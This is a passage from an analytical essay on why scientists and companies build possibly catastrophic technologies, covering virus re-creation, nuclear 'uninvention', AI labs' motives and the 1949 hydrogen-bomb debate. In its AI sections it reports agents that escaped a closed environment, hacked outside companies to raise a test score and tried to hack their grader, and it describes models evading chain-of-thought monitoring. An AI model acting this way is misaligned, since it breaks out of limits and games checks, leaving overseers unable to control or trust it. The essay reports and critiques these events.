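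The same uncertainty surrounds the death in autumn 2026 of Daria Shipilova, who worked at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia. Officials blamed severe pneumonia of unknown origin and denied any laboratory accident, but about 200 of her contacts reportedly went into quarantine or under observation (Young, 2026, *Russia’s plague lab mystery*). More than three weeks later, the authorities had not disclosed what caused the pneumonia. Nothing public connects her work with weapons. But after Sverdlovsk, few people abroad believe a denial from Moscow without evidence.

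### Bringing back lost viruses

Scientists have also re-created dangerous viruses openly. The influenza virus of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people and then disappeared in its original form. In 2005 Terrence Tumpey of the CDC and colleagues reported reconstructing it, using a genome that Jeffery Taubenberger's group had recovered from victims' remains. Tumpey's team wanted to know why the virus was so lethal, so that health authorities could recognise a similar strain and test drugs and vaccines against it.

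The CDC's biosafety and animal-care committees approved the experiments beforehand. Tumpey worked alone, after his colleagues had gone home, and took antiviral drugs as a precaution. The government asked its new advisory board on biosecurity to look at the papers only when they were about to appear. The board unanimously supported publication. The virus already existed by then, so the board could consider only whether to publish. Nobody outside the project had considered whether there was a need to recreate the virus.

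The critics objected to both the virus and the publication of its genome. The chemist Richard Ebright saw "a risk, verging on inevitability" of an accidental release. In the New York Times, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publishing the genome "extremely foolish", because they regarded the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody has reported a release in the two decades since, though this is weak evidence about a rare event. People would also have more immunity to the virus now than in 1918, because they have since caught related strains or been vaccinated against them. In 2010 researchers found that the vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice against the 1918 virus. That result makes an escape less alarming, and it is the kind of knowledge the project was meant to produce.

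Horsepox is a much less dangerous virus, but its re-creation caused at least as much concern. It may no longer exist in nature, and it is related to smallpox, which killed about three in ten people it infected before vaccination eradicated it. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta re-created horsepox with money from Tonix, an American drug company, and published the work in January 2018. Tonix wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also wanted to settle whether anyone could make a virus of this family from scratch, since governments were planning on the assumption that smallpox survived in only two official laboratories.

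Evans obtained approvals from his university and the Canadian authorities. But a WHO committee that heard about the work in 2016 noted that these bodies may not have fully appreciated its significance. American rules on dual-use research did not apply to a privately funded project in Canada. Two journals turned the paper down. PLOS ONE then accepted it after its dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

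Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, argued in 2018 that the project was unnecessary because modern smallpox vaccines with fewer side effects already existed and there was little demand for another. The CDC also had a sample of natural horsepox, though Tonix said it could not have used that sample commercially. Koblentz also feared that the paper would make it easier for someone to re-create smallpox. Evans conceded that he might have increased the risk, but said "the risk was always there".

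This is a form of the replaceability argument. It is stronger for a proof that something is possible than for a weapon, because other virologists could probably have supplied the proof within a few years. But Evans also chose to publish before governments had agreed on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Koblentz's objection to the claimed benefits seems more serious. Even a small risk of bringing back smallpox needs a considerable benefit to justify it, and a vaccine that few people needed was not enough. The United States stopped funding the re-creation of extinct agents in 2026.

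### Can a weapon be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the view, common among both builders and their critics, that a weapon cannot be uninvented. Tacit knowledge is know-how acquired through practice that cannot be fully written down, such as an experienced designer's sense of which calculations to trust. If making a bomb depends on such knowledge, the knowledge can be lost when the people who have it retire without training successors. A later government would still have the documents, but it would have to redo part of the original work.

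MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work relied on judgement that took years to learn. They also compared the early nuclear programmes. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet Union needed four years after the war to test a copy. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain took more than five years from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. Much of the delay in both countries came from producing plutonium, so these cases show that building a bomb is slow even with good information. They do not show how much of that time was spent recovering know-how.

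A later American failure shows the importance of know-how more clearly. Around 2000 the United States needed a fresh supply of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for an old warhead. It had made Fogbank before but had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had left. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the problems had added at least a year and nearly $70 million to the project. Engineers eventually found that the original material had worked because of an impurity whose importance its makers had never noticed and so could not have recorded.

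Similarly, in the Soviet anthrax programme, Stepnogorsk received written procedures from Sverdlovsk but still needed several years and dozens of specialists from existing plants to produce a working weapon, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Glenn Cross and Seth Carus likewise argue that progress in biotechnology does not automatically lead to new state weapons programmes. In the Center for Global Security Research's summary (2026), they point out that states have struggled to find military uses for biological weapons and suffer politically for having them.

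MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think that humanity could forget the bomb altogether. A second attempt would be easier than the first, if only because everyone would know that success was possible. Their argument still weakens the claim that nothing can be uninvented, because the question becomes how much time and effort rebuilding would take. If a state that had given up its weapons needed five years to rebuild them, other states would have five years to notice and respond. Builders who say that restraint is pointless because the knowledge will always exist overlook the value of this delay.

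The delay may be shrinking, especially in biology. Unlike a designer's judgement, a genome is digital information that anyone can copy perfectly. The WHO committee concluded that making horsepox had not required "exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills, significant funds or significant time". The work had cost about 100,000 dollars. But Evans was an expert on this family of viruses and may have underrated skills that he and Noyce used without thinking.

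AI could supply some of those skills to people who lack them, by giving advice that a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) consists of practical laboratory questions whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent on the test. The same year, the State Department judged that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons.

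Good answers from an AI model do not always lead to good laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks with either an AI model or only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and about 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. The trial ended in August 2025 and AI models have improved greatly since, so it is a poor guide to how much they can help novices now.

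Uninvention is a more realistic hope for nuclear weapons than for viruses. Even with better advice, anyone building a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which take large and conspicuous plants to make. Making a virus requires no comparable material, so once its genome is public, lack of know-how is a larger part of the remaining obstacle, and AI could make that know-how easier to acquire.

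### Reviving a weapon in secret and a virus in the open

Secret weapons programmes and open scientific projects fail at different kinds of control. Secrecy limits the spread of a capability. Leitenberg found that virtually nothing from the Soviet programme had apparently reached other countries, and much of the know-how that its staff never passed on will be lost when they die. But secrecy also hid the cause of 66 deaths, kept scientists from learning that the rival American programme did not exist, and left nobody outside the Soviet programme able to stop the work.

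Because the 1918 and horsepox projects were conducted openly, outsiders could dispute the benefits, examine the precautions and press for new rules. Within weeks of the 1918 paper, the CDC had added the virus to its list of restricted agents. But unlike a secret laboratory, which a government can close, a published genome cannot be withdrawn once thousands of people have copied it.

Secret and open programmes also need different remedies. Inspectors could expose a secret programme, but they would add little to an open project that already publishes what it does. An open project needs an independent review before the work begins, while refusing permission is still useful. Neither virus had a review at that stage of whether the benefits justified bringing it back.

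Published work can also help secret weapons programmes. After 1945 Soviet weapons scientists learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, and the Soviet Union apparently copied American bomblet designs from reports that the Pentagon had carelessly made public. Scientists who publish a dangerous result therefore have to consider laboratories they may not know exist.

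## Why do AI companies build what they say could be catastrophic?

OpenAI began with a version of the replaceability argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

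*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles their messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. The messages are better evidence of motive than a press release, though Altman was writing to Musk, a billionaire whose backing he wanted.

### Someone other than Google

Google was more clearly a real rival than Germany had been in 1939. It owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and it still builds some of the most capable models. But OpenAI's founders disagreed about how close DeepMind was to building anything dangerous. In February 2016 Musk thought its chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same day that DeepMind could not build AI yet because it lacked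 key ideas.

Musk feared DeepMind controlling AI more than he feared an accident. He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman likewise wanted to use AI for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest to him.

In his first email, Altman didn't address how a new competitor would affect the race. When OpenAI was announced in December 2015, he heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counter-offers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI in 2023. So an attempt to stop one company from winning alone helped create a race among at least four. That is an improvement if the main danger is one company ruling the world, but it is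 probably worse if the main danger is an accident, because in most race models more competitors means less caution.

The founders also planned safeguards against their own motives. Altman suggested in June 2015 that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, and in November that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But the plan assumed that the project would be cheap. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which includes more of the correspondence, reports that the founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that by that summer they and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. OpenAI created a for-profit company with capped profits in 2019.

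Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years. More than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still warning that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough. Brockman was right about the danger of a race but far too optimistic about safety, and that optimism made joining the race look much less risky than it was.

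### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's founders also wanted to be at the frontier because they thought safety researchers needed the largest models. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the most serious problems may appear only in systems with near-human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how those methods work as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

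This shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but they could have it without running a company that builds and sells them. Anthropic answers that somebody must also put new safety methods into real systems quickly, which takes an organisation that knows how to build those systems. This is a fair argument for staying close to the frontier, but not for advancing it. Anthropic held back at first. It trained the first Claude model in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and began to release it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the companies advancing the frontier.

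In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak objects that the document never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also asks why other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety research.

Dario Amodei's answer to that last question is a "race to the top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He writes that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. This is plausible where customers can see which product is safer, as in the market for safer chatbots that Tsoy modelled, but the incentive is much weaker when the dangers are hidden. Amodei still thinks the race to the top is worthwhile, but he now thinks that investing in risk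 prevention is not enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities. That amounts to conceding that the race has not made the industry safe enough.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the strategy "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The bet depends on powerful AI coming regardless, and Anthropic's own work makes its arrival more likely.

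The 2023 forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggests holding companies to such a condition by having each say which circumstances force it to build something so dangerous, and which observations would make it consider stopping. Anthropic did part of this in 2023, when it said that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, it would sound the alarm and try to direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. But it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, which makes them a poor trigger for stopping.

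### The events of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had withheld from release, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that the model could find more than ten thousand. This capability is clearly dual-use, because defenders and attackers need the same list of flaws and whoever acts on it first has the advantage.

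On 4 June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement. The company's typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The amount of code probably overstates progress, since writing more of it does not help a researcher choose which experiment to run. A more informative measure is the length of task that Anthropic's models could reliably complete alone, which was doubling about every four months. If that continued, it would increase eightfold in a year. Anthropic wrote that slowing development would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it.

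On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's escaped agents had also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a test of their hacking skills. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Amodei writes that the agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded it. Pachocki adds that they obeyed one limit from their training, not to manipulate people, but ignored others. OpenAI had therefore taught them a rule, but not the general principle of staying within what people had asked for.

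The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that agents become more capable without becoming better aligned. Pachocki disputes part of this, since he considers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he also reports that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to check this. The incident is therefore good evidence that a leading company could lose control of its agents in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how bad the next failure would be.

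These events changed what the companies were willing to say. Amodei had previously thought that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian states would keep going. In September he called for one. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for international pacing.

He defends the change by arguing that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, because waiting made the research more useful but also let competition grow until no company was willing to slow down alone. Waiting to pause also requires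 the companies to recognise when they are close to dangerous capabilities but have not yet reached them.

### Pachocki's argument, step by step

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* gives a fuller account than most company statements of why a builder might continue while doubting that it should. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power.
2. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to scale up.
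3. Only from the frontier can it influence what advanced AI does to the world.
4. Other people's AI will become dangerous, and defending against it will take powerful, aligned AI.
5. Even so, greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, is probably the wrong thing for researchers to do collectively.
6. They should therefore coordinate to slow down as needed, while using increasingly automated research to improve alignment and monitoring.

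Pachocki's claims about scale have good support, including evidence from the time. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He wrote that an academic laboratory had once been able to compete with Google, but that the smallest computing cluster that could keep up was now 10 to 100 times larger.

The link between being at the frontier and having influence is weaker. OpenAI's position has given it some influence. Altman has discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and the company's work on reasoning models led to a way of monitoring them. But if influence comes only from being at the frontier, a company can use it to argue for restraint but can't slow down much on its own without losing some of it.

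The same reasoning would also justify any next step, however dangerous. In 2017 it led OpenAI to seek far more computing power. Pachocki now applies it to recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI is focusing its research on because he sees it as "the only way to remain at the frontier".

OpenAI has some choice about which capabilities to develop. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, would prefer AI that is worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medicine. He blames competitive pressure for pushing companies the other way. A company that needs automated research to keep up with competitors has little reason to delay it.

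#### Defence against other AI

Pachocki calls defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI agents to break into all but the most secure computer systems. He expects some agents to pursue their own goals by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them. AI could also help someone engineer a pathogen. Defenders would need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act.

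Existing models could do much of this. Pachocki says there is a narrow window to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. That is a reason to give those models to defenders and to find and repair flaws quickly. Training a stronger model is a separate decision, and it creates another system that defenders may need to guard against, since the attackers in July were OpenAI's own agents.

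Whether defence requires speed depends on what attackers do. Suppose attackers have models six months behind the best ones. If OpenAI alone stopped, attackers would catch up with its models in six months, and defenders who relied on OpenAI would lose their advantage. If everyone advanced at half the speed, attackers would take a year to close the same gap in ability, so defenders would have twice as long to fix the flaws the best models found. The defence argument is therefore a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a much weaker objection to everyone slowing down together.

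Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of an AI brake scare us", argues that the two halves of Pachocki's case, that OpenAI must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, are incompatible and that only the first will ever happen. The two are logically compatible, because a builder can prefer that everyone slows down and still refuse to be the only one, as in the races described earlier where each firm stops only if the others do. The prediction may well be right, though, because a company can act on the first half alone but needs its rivals to cooperate on the second.

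#### Using AI to solve alignment

Pachocki also wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. People would have to be able to check its work, and OpenAI's main way of doing this is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

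Monitoring models through their written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and software tools that OpenAI does have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. The commentary on Huxiu objects that Pachocki would use something he does not understand to solve the problem of not understanding it, but concedes that scientists have often worked with tools they did not yet understand.

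Unlike a microscope, however, an automated researcher might have goals that lead it to mislead the person using it, so its usefulness for alignment depends on solving some of the alignment problem first. Pachocki's best reply is that training with human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring both came from the same work that made models more capable. That history shows safety research can benefit from better models, but not that it needs them to arrive at the present speed.

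#### What the essay commits OpenAI to

Pachocki promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common. He does not say how low confidence in alignment would have to be to make a slowdown necessary. He also says that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", but does not specify how long.

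Meanwhile OpenAI kept moving fast. It released Astra three days before Pachocki's essay, and two days after the essay it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. None of this contradicts the essay, but Pachocki worded it so cautiously that very little could contradict it.

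### Belief, money and status

There is good evidence that the founders believed what they said. Altman and Musk worried about AI in private in 2015, when they had no product to advertise. Some of the companies' later choices cost them money, such as Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude model for about a year and OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training after the July incident. Belief in the danger is also common among employees below the founders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and says that the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

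The same emails show that the founders saw their ideals as useful. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the public launch was to attract talented people. Sutskever wrote that publishing OpenAI's science was the right strategy for the time being, partly for recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". These remarks mean that a company's moral language is weak evidence of its motives, but they do not show that the founders were insincere, because people can believe in a cause and also use it to recruit.

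Money became more important as the projects grew. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not objected when Musk sought control of the company. Their admission is unusually good evidence because they made it to the people who had most reason to resent it.

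Far more money is now at stake. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk told a jury in 2026 that his $38 million in donations had helped to create an $800 billion company. His lawsuit claimed that OpenAI's leaders had unjustly enriched themselves by abandoning the non-profit mission. Musk was poorly placed to make this complaint, since OpenAI says he had demanded a majority of the for-profit company himself in 2017. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled a legal claim, but people can act within the law and still be strongly influenced by money.

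The desire for status and control is clearest in the same negotiations. Musk said he hated being a chief executive but had to be one so that everyone would know who was in charge. Brockman and Sutskever feared he could become a dictator over AGI, the same fear they had about DeepMind. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, because his stated reasons kept changing. OpenAI released these messages to embarrass Musk, so the selection is partisan, but it is very unlikely to have invented criticism of its own chief executive.

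These explanations can all be true at once. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google, then sought investors because computing power was expensive, and the investors expected a return. By 2026, someone at OpenAI who believed in the mission and someone who only wanted to be rich would usually have agreed about what to do next, and their different motives would have mattered mainly when caution would cost the company a lot of money.

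*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing company, and her account concerns only one model. If her account is accurate, though, the head of OpenAI was willing to mislead a colleague to avoid one of the company's own safety checks.

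### Do companies lobby against the rules they ask for?

A company's lobbying is another test of its sincerity, because complying with rules costs money and lobbying attracts less attention than an essay. Pachocki wants compulsory safety standards, which outside auditors could enforce. But New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposed mandates for third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

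OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he wanted such a policy and called its absence "the big issue". This does not answer Bores's complaint, which was about legally required audits. OpenAI might have a respectable reason to oppose a particular bill, such as preferring one national standard to many state ones. But it would have to show which audit law it would support. Until it does, its lobbying is better evidence of how much outside control it will accept than Pachocki's essay is.

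Lobbying against audits also fits badly with the popular theory that companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will pass rules only large companies can afford. A company with that plan should welcome expensive audits. Altman did think about how to time his calls for regulation. In June 2015 he told Musk he planned to hold back a letter on the subject until their laboratory was under way, then release it himself with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". His timing shows that he was thinking about publicity, but not that he had invented the danger.

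Another version of the theory is that frightening claims advertise a powerful product. Anthropic certainly told customers and governments how good its models were when it announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Goldstein reports that by June the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking operations. The Hugging Face disclosure is harder to explain as advertising, since few customers want agents that attack other companies. But OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the incident, because the victims could have disclosed it themselves.

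### Is the danger overstated?

Companies could be sincere about the danger and still be wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2016 that AI would never escape people's control "unless we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster. At the time, the disagreement was almost entirely about the future, and neither side had much evidence.

The Huxiu commentary makes a more detailed case against Pachocki, who describes AI as something developers grow rather than design. It argues that people don't need to explain a system fully to control it, since they choose the data, the training goal and the method, and can switch the machine off. It attributes the fear of AI to a Western tradition of stories about creations that turn on their makers, from *Jekyll and Hyde* to *The Terminator*, and contrasts these with an old Chinese tale in which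 the maker of a lifelike automaton simply takes it apart.

The distinction between explaining and controlling is sound, since doctors use drugs they do not fully understand and control the risk with trials and doses. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped the closed environment OpenAI had put them in, even though OpenAI had also chosen their data, goals and training methods. The story about the automaton works because its maker can take the machine apart whenever he likes. In practice, control depends on whether a company would notice a problem in time and be willing to switch off its most valuable product.

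While some outside critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers, Goldstein argues that Anthropic understated both the risks of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. Goldstein also notes that the company's June report on the subject never mentions China.

Many people who want AI development to continue mention little besides competition, and when Americans and Chinese make this argument, each gives the other side a reason to continue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A commentary published on Huxiu a day later said Chinese companies should keep their own pace because a slowdown would leave them permanently behind.

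## What happens to insiders who object?

People who come to think their own work is dangerous can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice. Umoh applies these terms to AI researchers, who have access and influence if they stay and the freedom to speak in public if they leave. Hirschman also pointed out that exit is incomplete when an organisation produces something that harms everybody. For example, a physicist who quits a weapons laboratory can still die in a nuclear war.

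Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project under orders not to explain why, so he could leave but could not voice his objections. Few insiders have had a better chance to object than several of the project's leading scientists did five years later, when the American government asked them whether it should build a much larger bomb.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. The "Super", as they called it, would use an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington at the end of October, and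 none would endorse the programme.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) told the Atomic Energy Commission that its reasons for opposing the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, came "in large part" from the weapon's technical nature. Deuterium was cheap, but igniting it would almost certainly take tritium, a much rarer form of hydrogen that the country would have to make in reactors. Only exploding a bomb could show whether a design worked, so the programme might need many tests. The committee still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

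The advisers also doubted that the bomb would add much military strength. Its power was limited only by what a ship or aircraft could carry, but the area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb destroys about 100 times the area, and one 100 times as powerful destroys about 22 times the area. The committee's own range was 20 to 100 times the area. Even a very large Super would thus destroy about as much area as 100 atomic bombs, and the United States had about 170 atomic bombs by the end of 1949. Six of the advisers concluded that if the Soviet Union used a Super, reprisals with atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

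These men objected on moral grounds to only one weapon. In the same report they asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and for studies of how to expand production. The weapon they opposed had no special purpose except to devastate a vast area. The same six advisers, who included Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide" and said that nobody should ever produce one. By abstaining, they argued, the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war.

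The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used even stronger language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles.

The majority wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally, but Fermi and Rabi wanted to make this depend on a similar pledge from the Soviet Union. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test, and the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if anyone cheated. Their position is consistent, since someone can think a weapon evil and still think it worse for only one side to have it. It was also easier to defend in Washington, where the usual objection to restraint was that Stalin would not reciprocate.

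The majority's case had a weakness of its own. In their moral argument, the six advisers emphasised that the bomb's power was unlimited, but in their military argument they said existing weapons could do nearly as much damage. If 100 atomic bombs dropped on cities would do the same harm, it is hard to see why the Super belonged in "a totally different category", as they claimed. Their best answer was probably that a bomb delivered by ship could be far larger than anything an aircraft could carry.

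### The case for building

The Atomic Energy Commission was divided too. In November its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman a memorandum setting out both sides (Lilienthal, 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). He and two other commissioners opposed developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted the United States to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to announce that it would build the bomb. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have "no good effect on the Kremlin". All five accepted that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans.

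Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, answered that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed. He wanted to use the time for new talks because he thought the Soviet atomic bomb had made the 1946 plan for international control obsolete.

Strauss wrote to Truman on 25 November that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and urged him to develop it with the highest priority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. They considered it folly to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another, because war itself was immoral and the blame belonged to whoever started it.

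The physicist Edward Teller had been pressing for the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was known, since the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a 1945 letter to Fermi in which he wrote that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. Teller took this as a reason to go ahead, but for the objectors such a delay was a large part of what restraint could achieve.

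Galison and Bernstein show that most of the scientists changed sides at least once. Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947. They turned against it again in October 1949, just as a crash programme had become a real possibility. Teller was the most consistent, though this is not obviously a virtue, because the bomb's prospects and relations with the Soviet Union had both changed a great deal in those years.

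### Truman's decision and the new design

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work on all atomic weapons would continue, including the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee had argued that the United States could defend itself without a hydrogen bomb, not that the Soviet Union was incapable of building one, so Truman's question did not address its argument.

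Oppenheimer and Conant thought about resigning. Acheson asked them not to resign or make any public statement, and both stayed on the committee until their terms ended in 1952. Outsiders also found it hard to object. In the spring of 1950, the commission had 3,000 copies of Scientific American burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe had refused to work on the bomb, but he joined after the Korean War began. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he might still be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos.

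The committee was right to doubt the design it had examined, in which an atomic explosion would heat one end of a mass of deuterium and the burning was supposed to spread. Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated in 1950 that it would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated and would probably fizzle out even then. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller came up with a better design, which used the energy of the atomic explosion to compress the fuel before igniting it. Oppenheimer and other former opponents supported it at a meeting that June. The first test, in November 1952, released as much energy as about 700 Hiroshima bombs.

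Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme had been "a tortured thing", but that the 1951 design was technically so sweet that nobody could argue about it. When people see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and they argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

This fits badly with the majority's statement that nobody should ever produce the bomb. A better design didn't answer the moral objection, and arguably strengthened it, since the weapon was now likely to work. Perhaps the technical doubts had mattered more than the moral language suggested. Or perhaps Oppenheimer still had his moral objection but thought it pointless to repeat once the president had decided. His own explanation is less flattering, and resembles Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 admission that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

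### The security hearing of 1954

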